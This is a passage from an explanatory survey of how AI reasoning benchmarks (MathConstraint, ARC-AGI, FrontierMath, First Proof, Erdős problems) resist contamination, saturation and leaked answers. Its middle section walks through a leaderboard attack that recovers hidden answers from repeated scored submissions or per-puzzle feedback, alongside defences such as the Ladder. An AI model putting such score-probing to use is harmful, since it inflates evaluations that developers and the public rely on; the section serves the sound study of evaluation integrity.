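In *MathConstraint*, Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) built a generator of harder puzzles. It covers 39 types of problem, such as placing queens on a chessboard, colouring graphs and arranging golfers into groups so that nobody plays with the same person twice. For each puzzle, a solver first determines whether a solution exists. The model must give a solution or say that none exists, and the solver checks any proposed solution against the original constraints.

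Pati and colleagues first made an easy set of 266 puzzles. When the best models did well on it, they ran the generator again with larger puzzles and more problem types, which gave a hard set of 329. The last column shows scores when the models could also write and run Python code, with SAT solvers and similar programs available:

| Model | Easy set | Hard set | Hard set with code |
|---|---|---|---|
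| GPT-5.5 | 87.6% | 66.9% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 85.0% | 58.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2% | 51.7% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 42.6% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.7% | 39.5% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 18.5% | 70.5% |

The average score of the ten strongest models without code fell from 80.5% to 42.0%. The generator had made a nearly saturated test hard again without anyone writing new puzzles by hand.

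Some of this fall comes from how Pati and colleagues chose the puzzles. They kept a puzzle for the hard set only if at least one leading model had failed it. Suppose every model solves the same 60 puzzles out of 100, and each solves half of the other 40. They all score 80%. If the test maker throws out the 60 that everyone solved, the scores drop to 50%, though no puzzle has become harder. We can't tell how much of the fall from 80.5% to 42.0% came from this selection.

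The hard set also shows why it matters that models have to produce a solution. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Pati and colleagues ran without extended reasoning, correctly judged whether a solution existed for 72% of the puzzles but gave a fully correct answer to only 18.5%. On a yes-or-no test, it would have looked almost as good as GPT-5.5, which judged 79% correctly. A program that always answered "impossible" would have given more fully correct answers than Sonnet, because 30.7% of the puzzles are impossible.

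Both sets are now on Hugging Face, so they can leak into training data like any other published puzzles. The generator protects against this only if testers keep using it to make new ones.

### Did the problem actually get harder?

A program can also make items harder by rewriting their text. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, October 2026) introduced P2NPCBench, which helps to distinguish items that are hard because of their wording from items whose underlying problem is hard. Each of its 12 pairs contains an easy problem and an NP-complete problem that differ in one detail.

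One pair of problems involves colouring the points of a network so that connected points always have different colours. With two colours, this is easy and takes time proportional to the size of the network. A solver can colour any point red, its neighbours blue, their neighbours red and so on, until either every point is coloured or two neighbours have the same colour, which proves that no two-colouring exists. With three colours, the problem is NP-complete. A point may have more than one allowed colour, and a wrong choice may not cause a conflict until much later.

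The models had to write a Python program to solve each problem. To remove familiar textbook wording, Sayeedi and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each one, up to ten times, until a panel of four other models failed it. Automatic checks were meant to ensure that the answers stayed the same. In a sample of 480 rewritten problems, human reviewers found 20 that had changed the task or introduced an error. Sayeedi and colleagues removed these, but if the unchecked problems had a similar error rate, about 70 faulty ones would remain in a set of 2,114.

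All 12 models did worse on the NP-complete problems, averaging 35.4% on them and 63.8% on the others. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest, solved every version of two-colouring but only 52.4% of the versions of three-colouring. The models mostly had trouble writing a correct program for a more complicated task, rather than a fast enough one. In a separate comparison, giving programs ten times as long to run raised accuracy on the NP-complete problems only from 28.5% to 31.9%. About a fifth of the failures on these problems came from programs that were malformed or cut off before the end.

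The rewriting lowered accuracy by 19.5 points on the NP-complete problems and by 29.6 points on the easy ones. It changed only the text, so the lower scores don't mean that the rewritten puzzles take more computation to solve. The larger drop on easy problems may mean that the models had relied on textbook wording to recognise which standard algorithm to use. But the models also started with higher scores on those problems, which left more room for a drop.

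### Training against a verifier

A model can't have seen the answers to newly generated puzzles in training, but it may have seen methods for solving them. Researchers have studied SAT solvers for decades, and textbooks explain how they work. A model trained on this material can apply those methods to any puzzle the generator produces.

Generated puzzles can leak too, because anyone who runs the same code with the same random seeds (the starting values that determine a program's random choices) should get the same puzzles. NPPC's code is public, and Yang and colleagues list the three seeds they used. A test maker who wants new puzzles has to choose new seeds and keep them secret until after the test.

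Even if a test's seeds are secret, developers can run the generator themselves and train on millions of similar puzzles. Reinforcement learning with a verifier needs no human solutions. For each puzzle the generator produces, the model makes several attempts, the verifier scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

In his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes a "law" that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that help training. Nearly all popular benchmarks share four of them, and the fifth is a continuous reward that ranks good answers above mediocre ones. If Wei is right, puzzle generators will quickly stop being useful as tests, because the properties that make their puzzles easy to mark also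 make them good training material. His prediction covers only solvable tasks, though. Anyone can check a factorisation of a very large number, but that doesn't mean a model can learn to find one.

In *NP-Engine*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) built generators and verifiers for ten problems and trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 5,000 puzzles, starting with the easier ones. They made the reward continuous by comparing each valid answer with that of a conventional program that finds good but not always perfect solutions. If the program finds a round trip of 100 kilometres and the model finds one of 200, the model gets half a point, plus one point for presenting its answer in the right format, or 1.5 in total. An impossible route in the right format gets the same one point for format but loses 1.5, for a total of −0.5.

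Training raised the share of valid answers from 29.6% to 93.1%, slightly above the 91.5% of OpenAI's much larger o3. But the average quality of the answers, measured against the conventional program and counting invalid ones as zero, rose only from 14.6% to 46.6%, compared with 76.9% for o3. On the two route-planning problems, the model learned to follow the rules much better than it learned to find short routes: 98.2% of its answers were valid, but their average quality was less than a third of the conventional program's.

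### Is practice on the generator cheating?

Srivastava and colleagues count learning a general strategy from similar problems as genuine learning, and say their test is meant to measure it. This is reasonable in a limited sense, since a model that can solve new 3-SAT puzzles after practising on a million others has learned to solve that kind of puzzle.

But the model may have learned something about the generator instead. If every puzzle contains a planted solution, the model can learn to count likes and dislikes. If every puzzle has a ratio of 1, it can learn to look for variables that appear in only one way. Both tricks also work on new puzzles from the same generator, so changing the seed won't reveal them. A tester can find them by changing the generator, for example by planting two opposite solutions or moving the ratio closer to 4.27. Yang and colleagues warn about such overfitting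 and advise against training specifically for NPPC.

Li and colleagues also tested their model on five unrelated benchmarks. Its average score rose by 3.2 points, from 50.4% to 53.6%, compared with a gain of 63.5 points for valid answers on the puzzles it was trained on. Even the small gain is uncertain, because one of the five benchmarks is MATH-500, and Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models can improve on it even with random rewards. The largest gain, 6.1 points, was on a test of following instructions, and Li and colleagues attribute it partly to their reward design.

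Whether practice spoils the test depends on what the tester wants to conclude. If a company needs a model to schedule meetings, and the puzzles resemble its real schedules, practice is good preparation. But it makes the score badly misleading as a measure of general reasoning. NP-Engine's model produced slightly more valid answers than o3, which doesn't show that it reasons better. Comparisons between models are fair only if testers know how much each was trained on similar puzzles, and developers rarely publish that.

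Yang and colleagues expect that as training improves the models, the generator will produce bigger puzzles to keep up. Bigger puzzles can keep a test from saturating, but practice on the same kinds of problem still raises scores. Testers who want to measure general reasoning therefore also need kinds of problem that developers haven't trained their models on.

### When the model may call a solver

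Size also matters much less once a model can run code. A SAT solver could solve any of NPPC's 3-SAT puzzles in a fraction of a second. Yang and colleagues argue that models can't beat their test by using tools, because no known program solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time. But that limit concerns how solving time grows as puzzles get larger, and it doesn't prevent a program from quickly solving puzzles of the size they used.

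A model with a solver has to translate the text into constraints, choose a suitable program and interpret the result. On MathConstraint's hard set, access to code raised the average score of the six closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI from 43.8% to 71.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 52 points and moved from last among the six to fourth, because it was good at describing the problem to a program that could search for solutions, which it did poorly without code. On the same set, OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS-120B, did slightly worse with code, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained less than two points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also lost 11 points on the easy set.

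The scores also depend on how often the model may use the tools. Pati and colleagues allowed eight rounds of running code. They calculated that some models would have scored up to 37 points lower with only four.

Which score is more useful depends on what it is for. The score with code is the better guide for someone who wants a delivery schedule, because they will let the model use a solver, but anyone testing whether a model can keep track of a long chain of choices by itself has to take the solver away. A test maker could try to make puzzles that are too hard even for solvers, using far more variables and a ratio near 4.27. But if the solver can't find a solution, the test maker can't use it to confirm that one exists, and planting one brings back Professor Grouse's problem of hiding it well enough.

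## Hidden puzzle sets and what repeated submissions reveal: ARC-AGI

A test maker can write puzzles by hand and keep them secret instead of generating new ones for every test. The best-known reasoning test of this kind is ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has released two more.

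### A puzzle and the people who see it

Each puzzle in the first two versions shows typically three example pairs of coloured grids and an input grid whose output the solver has to draw. Suppose that in every example, a blue line runs across the grid until it meets a grey cell and then turns right. The test input might have three grey cells, so the line has to turn three times. The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver has two attempts and must get every cell right.

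Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that every puzzle follows a different rule, so that nobody can prepare for a particular one. The puzzles require only basic ideas about objects, shapes and counting. A solver can check a proposed rule against the examples, but a wrong rule may fit them too, so the final grid must be checked against an answer key.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, gets no instructions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying the few available actions.

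All three versions have public, semi-private and private sets. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) and the foundation's own paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) give these sizes:

| Set | Who sees it | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | 800 | 1,120 | 25 |
| Semi-private | The foundation and the servers of companies whose models it tests | 100 | 120 | 55 |
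| Private | The foundation and a few partners | 100 | 120 | 55 |

The foundation runs an annual competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. Competitors submit a program, which runs on the hidden puzzles without internet access. *Continual-ARC* (2026), which uses the same arrangement for its own private set, explains that a competitor's machine could keep any puzzles sent to it.

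### How a hidden set wears out

Companies such as OpenAI and Google don't share their best models, so the foundation has to send the semi-private puzzles to the companies' servers, where they could be kept. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that these puzzles "carry some risk of leakage", and the foundation describes the risk for ARC-AGI-3 as small.

The company doesn't get the answer key, but its server also handles the model's answers. If the foundation announces a score of 95%, the company knows nearly all of those answers are right. The logs therefore become more useful as models improve. In ARC-AGI-3, the game shows when a level is complete, and the same moves will complete it again, so even a poor player's logs can contain solutions. The foundation showed this on the 25 public games with a program that scores 100% by replaying human players' moves. No company is known to have trained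 on logs of the hidden puzzles.

A hidden set can also become a less reliable test even if nobody sees its puzzles, because developers use their scores to decide what to change. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes ten scored runs of an open model on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set, during which the score rose from 25.00% to 56.67%. Much of this was probably real improvement. For example, one step that included fixing a timeout fault raised the score from 32.64% to 44.17%. But the only version scored twice got 54.44% and then 55.28%, so small differences between versions can be luck. If developers keep whichever version scores highest, the reported score will include some of that luck.

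ARC-AGI-1's private set had been used to score far more submissions. ARC Prize warned at the end of 2024 that competitors had made about 10,000 submissions and that the set's 100 puzzles had not changed since 2019. It said this created some risk of overfitting, which means that programs fit those puzzles better than new ones.

### Getting 65% without reading the questions

In theory, scores alone can reveal a great deal. Suppose a test has 400 hidden yes-or-no items and reports each submission's total score. An attacker who knows nothing about the subject can proceed as follows:

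1. Submit 100 lists of random answers. Each list gets 200 items right on average, but the typical score is about 8 above or below that.
2. Invert every list that scores below half. A list with 192 right answers has 208 after the attacker changes every yes to no and every no to yes. The 100 lists now average about 208, or 52%.
3. For each item, give the answer that most of the lists give. On average, 52 of the 100 votes are right, with a standard deviation of 5. The majority is wrong when bad luck costs the right answer more than two votes, which happens about 35% of the time.

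The combined list gets about 65% of the items right. It would get about 58% with 25 submissions, 79% with 400 and 94% with 1,600. When the number of submissions k is well below the number of items n, the gain over guessing is roughly √(k/n) divided by π, so four times as many submissions double the gain. The list doesn't help on new items, where the attacker still gets 50% right.

Blum and Hardt (2015) analysed a slightly weaker attack in *The Ladder*. Their attacker discards the lists that score below half instead of inverting them. This attack would give about 61% in this example, but its gain also grows as √(k/n). They simulated it on 12,000 items, 4,000 of which counted towards the public leaderboard. As the attacker made more submissions, the combined list's leaderboard score rose, while its accuracy on the other 8,000 items stayed at about half.

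### Revealing fewer scores

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old best score. They suggest setting the margin with a statistical test, which gives about 14 items in the 400-item example. If the first random list gets 200 right, a later one needs at least 215 to produce a new score, and has a 7% chance of doing so. The next new score requires at least 230, which a random list reaches about once in 600 tries. An attacker who submits 100 lists will therefore usually see only one new score after the first, which is far too little information for a useful vote.

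Blum and Hardt proved that, with high probability, the Ladder's error is at most about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), up to a constant factor. With 100,000 items and 100,000 submissions, that expression is about 0.06, while the inverting attack would beat guessing by 0.29 if the organiser reported every score. With only 400 items and 100 submissions, the expression is 0.30, about twice what the attack gains, so the theorem guarantees little for a test as small as ARC-AGI. The calculation with the 14-item margin is more encouraging, but it covers only this attack. Some inflation is unavoidable because the best of 100 random lists gets about 56% right by chance.

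The Ladder also assumes that competitors don't open extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden items has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of accounts to maintain the same accuracy.

Honest submissions do much less damage than this attack. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the rankings barely changed, because the ordinary leaderboard had shown little overfitting. They suggest that people who only check whether their latest version is clearly better than their last are, in effect, already following the Ladder's rule.

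Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a related method in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The organiser runs a competitor's program on both a public training set and the hidden set. If the two scores are close, the competitor learns only that. If they differ too much, the organiser reports the hidden-set score with random noise added. A program that guesses at random will usually get about half right on both sets, so its owner learns almost nothing about the hidden answers. The number of programs the organiser can safely test grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the competitor doesn't overfit more than a limited number of times. That limit grows with the square of the set's size.

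This guarantee requires the public and hidden items to be random samples from the same source. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't meet this requirement because its designers deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones and harder.

### Why random guessing fails on grids

The voting attack works because ruling out one answer to a yes-or-no item reveals the right one. An attacker learns almost nothing from ruling out one grid, since even a three-by-three grid has 10⁹ possible colourings and a ten-by-ten grid has 10¹⁰⁰. A hundred random submissions to ARC-AGI-2 would all score zero, so the attacker would have no reason to invert any of them or to prefer one to another. If ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles had been yes-or-no items, 10,000 scores would have been more than enough to recover all 100 answers, but because the answers were grids, random submissions would have recovered none.

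Feedback on individual puzzles is much more dangerous, because it confirms when a grid is correct. Suppose a program produces ten candidate grids for each of 120 puzzles, including the right one for 100 of them, and can enter two candidates per puzzle in each submission. If the organiser reports which puzzles it got right, five submissions are enough to try every candidate, and the score rises to 83% even though the program is no better at choosing among its candidates.

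The developer can do this without seeing the puzzles. If the program always produces the same candidates in the same order, the developer only has to store which of the five pairs was right for each puzzle, which takes fewer than 300 bits for all 120 puzzles.

When the organiser reports only the total, the developer can change the answer to one puzzle at a time and see whether the total goes up. That could take several hundred submissions, though cleverer methods would need fewer. A Ladder with a fixed margin of five percentage points would hide any gain of up to six puzzles, including real progress. Kaggle limits how often people can submit, and the ARC competition bases the final ranking on the private set, which it doesn't use for the scores competitors see during the contest.

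The winner of the first ARC-AGI-1 competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles, but ARC Prize reports that the entrants between them solved 49%. Someone with feedback on each puzzle could have combined these answers and more than doubled the winning score without solving anything new.

### The scores from 2020 to December 2026

ARC-AGI-1 lasted several years. Competitors in the foundation's 2024 competition reached a winning score of 53.5%, largely by adjusting a model's weights on each puzzle's examples during the test. By June 2026, another system had scored 94.5% on the semi-private set. Its developer describes it in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026).

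ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles that take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24.03% on its private set. In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. In the 2026 competition, four teams passed 85% on the private set, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

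The rise on ARC-AGI-3 was even faster. At launch, the best frontier model scored 0.5%, while at least two of the ten people who tried each game had completed it the first time they saw it. A level's score depends on the square of the player's efficiency, so a player who takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and later levels count for more. In a five-level game, a model that completed only the first level and took four times as many actions as the baseline would score about 0.4%. Models may therefore have scored this low at launch even if they were able to finish some of the easy opening levels.

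These are some of the scores since then:

| Model | When reported | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | not reported |

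In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes in its visible replies. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. The adapted setup followed a complaint from OpenAI, which wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that these two features had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

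ARC Prize will now report both results, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, so it's better for comparing models from different companies. The adapted setup is arguably closer to the test that people took, since human players remember what they were thinking from one move to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% is therefore a fair sign that a current model can play these games as efficiently as people, while its 70.3% shows that it still depends on access to its earlier reasoning.

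### Did the answers leak?

The competition results are the best evidence that leaked answers don't explain the rise. Chen's 91.25% came from a program running offline on puzzles that don't go to any company's server. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition under the same conditions, with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another high-ranking entry, which scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. The program tried short sequences of actions and recorded which rules it had confirmed and which it had ruled out.

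The results for commercial models are less clear, because their games do pass through company servers. But GPT-6 Astra's results look more like working out the games than recalling them. It did much worse without its earlier reasoning, which a model that remembered the winning moves would have little need for. In the standard setup, its score also rose from 17.5% on the low reasoning setting to 62.7% on the highest, though it got 35.2% with the setting at "none".

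Astra's efficiency is weaker evidence. With the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, but it could have done so either by working out the rules quickly or by already knowing them.

High scores on the public games, by contrast, mean very little. *Kepler* (2026) counts five systems with scores of 99% or more on the community leaderboard, where developers report their own results, and points out that such a score doesn't show whether a system worked out its answers or looked them up. For this reason, the foundation leaves public games out of its official scores.

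### Practice on similar puzzles

Chollet and colleagues are more worried about familiarity with the format. When they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI puzzles, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. They conclude that its training data must have contained a good deal of ARC material.

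This isn't surprising, because the public puzzles have been online since 2019, and it doesn't show that the model had seen any hidden ones. But the hidden puzzles in the first two versions closely resemble the public ones, so models could practise on generated puzzles, as with the NP-complete problems in the previous section. Chollet and colleagues believe something like this has happened, whether by accident or on purpose, but say they "cannot precisely quantify" how much it helps.

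The launch of ARC-AGI-3 offers a rough test of this explanation. Claude models had been making good progress on the grid puzzles, yet Opus 4.6 scored only 0.5% on the unfamiliar games. We would expect a drop like this if much of the earlier progress had come from familiarity with the grids. But the games also require exploration, the scoring penalizes wasted moves, and the standard setup withholds a model's earlier reasoning, so we can't infer from the drop how much practice had contributed to that progress.

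Preparing for particular games can help. The foundation had researchers build software around Opus 4.6 using three public games, then tested it on the others. In a variant of one game, the model's score rose from 0% to 97.1%, while in another it stayed at 0%. The software's strategies worked in only some games.

It is harder to say how much practice contributed to the scores of late 2026. Developers have had the 25 public games since March and could have trained on generated imitations of them. The hidden games resemble the public ones less than in earlier versions, which should limit the benefit of such training but won't remove it. Better reasoning probably accounts for a large part of the rise. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting with the adapted setup, and its notes in the standard setup recorded objects, rules and unfinished plans for the current game. But without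 knowing what the developers trained on, outsiders can't separate the effect of better reasoning from that of practice. Marcus (2026), a frequent critic of language models, called the system impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but wrote that nobody yet knows how robustly it can model new games.

The adapted scores are now too close to 100% to distinguish the best models, and Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. It is meant to test whether AI can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

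## Unpublished and unsolved research problems as tests that work once

The makers of ARC-AGI try to keep a set of puzzles usable for years. Other test makers accept that a problem will work only once, which lets them publish it straight away. An early example comes from cryptography.

### The RSA Factoring Challenge

In March 1991, RSA Laboratories published a list of large numbers, each the product of two primes, and offered cash for the factors of some of them. RSA encryption is safe only if nobody can factor such numbers, and the challenge showed how large a number people could factor in practice.

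Anyone can check in seconds that 53 × 61 = 3,233, but someone who starts from 3,233 and tries the primes in order has to test 16 of them to reach 53. The RSA Factoring Challenge used much larger numbers, but one multiplication was still enough to check an answer, so RSA needed no answer key. The company said it had destroyed the hard disk of the computer that generated the numbers, so that nobody had the factors.

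The most famous of these numbers, RSA-129, is older than the challenge. The inventors of RSA published the 129-digit number in *Scientific American* in August 1977, along with an encrypted message that its factors would decode. About 600 volunteers factored it between September 1993 and April 1994 using some 1,600 machines, and the decoded message read "The Magic Words are Squeamish Ossifrage".

RSA-129 lasted almost 17 years as a test, but after the volunteers published its factors, anyone could solve it by copying 64 digits and doing one division. The smallest number on the 1991 list, with 100 digits, lasted two weeks. Many of the largest are still unsolved.

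Researchers can still use a factored RSA number to time a new factoring program, because they can read the program's code and see that the factors aren't stored there. They can't check a language model's weights for stored answers in this way. RSA numbers are also easy to replace, since a computer can quickly multiply two new primes, whereas new research problems take experts a lot of work to produce.

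### FrontierMath and its sponsor

FrontierMath, a test from the research group Epoch AI, consists of original problems by expert mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. A model taking the test can run Python code while it works, and it submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula. That answer is checked against an answer key, so Epoch AI has published only 12 of the problems.

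However, OpenAI commissioned and owns FrontierMath's 300 core problems and has access to their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The exception is a held-out set of 50 problems. Epoch AI was still finalising that set at the time, and OpenAI would get only the questions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about these arrangements.

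Epoch AI later added 50 harder problems, called Tier 4. It published two, gave OpenAI 28 with their solutions, and withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 shared problems (18%) and 10 of the 20 withheld ones (50%). If OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions, we would expect it to do better on the shared problems. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, so the withheld problems were probably easier for the model. The comparison rules out a large benefit from access to the solutions, but it could miss a small one.

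Errors in the problems may have distorted the scores more. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the test's 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. Few people can see a private problem, so few can notice errors in it.

GPT-5.2 Pro's 31% was a record for Tier 4 when Epoch AI reported it. By September 2026, AI systems had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once. The Chinese technology site 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last one and that Epoch AI now considered the tier saturated. This total combines all models and runs, so it doesn't show that any single model can solve every problem in one run. When GPT-5.2 Pro set its record, it had solved 15 problems in its run, while all models and runs together had solved 17.

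### Physics problems and mistakes in the key

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test of 71 challenges that more than 50 physicists wrote from their own research. Many results in physics are simple values such as 0, 1/2 or π, which a model might guess, so the physicists asked for answers such as a decimal number with several digits or a complicated formula. GPT-5, the best model tested, solved 5.7% of the challenges without tools and 12.6% with code and web search.

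An answer key can contain mistakes in any subject, and a strong model may expose them. Suppose a model's answers match the key on 45 of 50 unpublished problems. The examiners recheck the other five and find that the model was right and the key was wrong on three, so the model's score rises to 48.

Exposure to the key can't explain those three answers, because a model that had memorised the key would have repeated its mistakes. But corrections of this kind can favour the model whose answers prompt them. If examiners recheck only the answers that disagree with the key, they will find correct answers that they had marked wrong, but not wrong answers that match a faulty key.

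### First Proof

Most research in mathematics aims at a proof rather than a number. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), which contains ten questions from their own work. They had solved each question with a proof of roughly five pages or less, but had never posted or presented the proofs. The proofs stayed encrypted until February 13, and until then anyone could try the questions with any AI system.

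The mathematicians had tried about 20 questions on commercial models and dropped any for which a model found an existing answer they hadn't known about. This carried a small risk of exposing the questions, since Google kept such chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. They acknowledged from the start that nobody could use the questions again.

According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, AI systems together solved at least six of the ten problems, but some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check. It was also hard to tell how much the people using the systems had helped. OpenAI, for instance, said that people had chosen some of its entries as the best of a few attempts, and that the evaluation was not properly controlled.

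The organisers therefore ran the next two rounds themselves, giving each system 24 hours and no human help:

| Round | Longest human proof | Who ran the systems | Who graded | Problems solved by at least one system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 5 pages | Participants | Informal online discussion | At least 6 of 10 |
| June 2026 | 8 pages | Organisers | About 30 experts | 7 of 10 |
| October 2026 | 12 pages | Organisers | About 30 experts | 10 of 10 |

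In June, at least two experts read each of the 39 submitted proofs without knowing which system had written it. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, counted a proof as a pass if it needed at most minor revisions. Some proofs were borderline, and Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives the best system's score as "six or seven".

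Keeping the answers unpublished stopped the systems from seeing them in advance, but the systems could still draw on methods published for similar problems. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar one. Several solutions reused the earlier paper's terms, labels and even whole lines without citing it. On a problem about random processes, by contrast, one system found an approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the experts.

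In October, ProofCouncil, an academic team's system that combines several commercial models, had the best score, 9 out of 10. GPT-6 Astra scored 7 on its own. First Proof (2026) notes that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. But the problems were new, the human proofs could be longer, and the scoring had changed. A score of around 6 out of 10 also has a standard error of about 1.5 problems, so even without those differences, chance could easily produce a gain of two.

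Developers who missed the October round can still try its problems, but under weaker conditions. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a later test of another system. Its developers kept the system offline because the solutions were now public, and they used a second language model to compare the results with the published answers instead of having experts read the proofs.

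### Open problems that a program can check

First Proof's contributors know that their problems have solutions. Epoch AI has a collection of problems that nobody had solved when it added them. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* explains that Epoch AI chose problems whose proposed solutions can be checked by a program.

One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid with 668 rows and 668 columns in which every entry is +1 or −1 and any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can check a grid in a few seconds at most, because comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows takes only about 149 million steps. Finding such a grid is much harder, because there are 2 to the power 446,224 ways to fill it in. In August 2026, Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI after a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution by three people and Claude.

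Some problems fit this format less well because they require a construction that works for every whole number. No program can test every number, so the verifier runs the proposed method on large numbers for which nobody knows a construction. Success is strong evidence that the method works in general, but not proof. Epoch AI removed two problems in July because their verifiers weren't reliable enough at recognising correct solutions, according to its change log, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. One was to find a method for deciding whether a single crossing change can untie a given knot.

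Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that the first problem AI solved was a conjecture from 2019, which the mathematicians who posed it had tried several times to prove. Epoch AI later removed this problem too, because in hindsight it wasn't notable enough. Its policy is to remove solved problems, since a later system could look up the answers.

The *UQ* collection (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 500 questions left unanswered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, including some that no program can check. Other language models screen each answer a model proposes, and people then examine those that pass. In the original study, the best model's answers passed the screening on 15% of the questions, and people confirmed that some of these were correct. The share of correct answers is probably lower than 15%, because a wrong answer can still pass the screening.

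### When "unsolved" means that nobody has found the paper

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, lists on his website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his website, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Weil deleted his post.

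Finding those papers was useful, since Bloom had missed them. But it showed skill at searching, whereas the announcement suggested that GPT-5 had produced new mathematics. A test maker who relied on the website would have made the same mistake. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026), for example, call their collection of 1,029 open conjectures a "zero-contamination benchmark", which is true only if nobody has overlooked a solution to any of them.

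*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao, who points out that solutions can depend on existing work to different degrees. A model may repeat a published proof, or combine known results in a way that would count as research if a person did it. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. Others were famous, such as the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an AI had disproved it.

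Bloom and Epoch AI therefore built a new test from 68 Erdős conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that Bloom considered especially interesting and difficult. Mathematicians have worked on most of them for decades, so these are much less likely than obscure problems to have a forgotten solution.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Checking a proof written in ordinary language can take a long time. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts spent more than 500 hours checking 200 AI solutions to competition problems step by step, including several rounds of review. That is more than two and a half hours per solution on average. Research proofs are often longer, and few people may know the field well enough to judge them.

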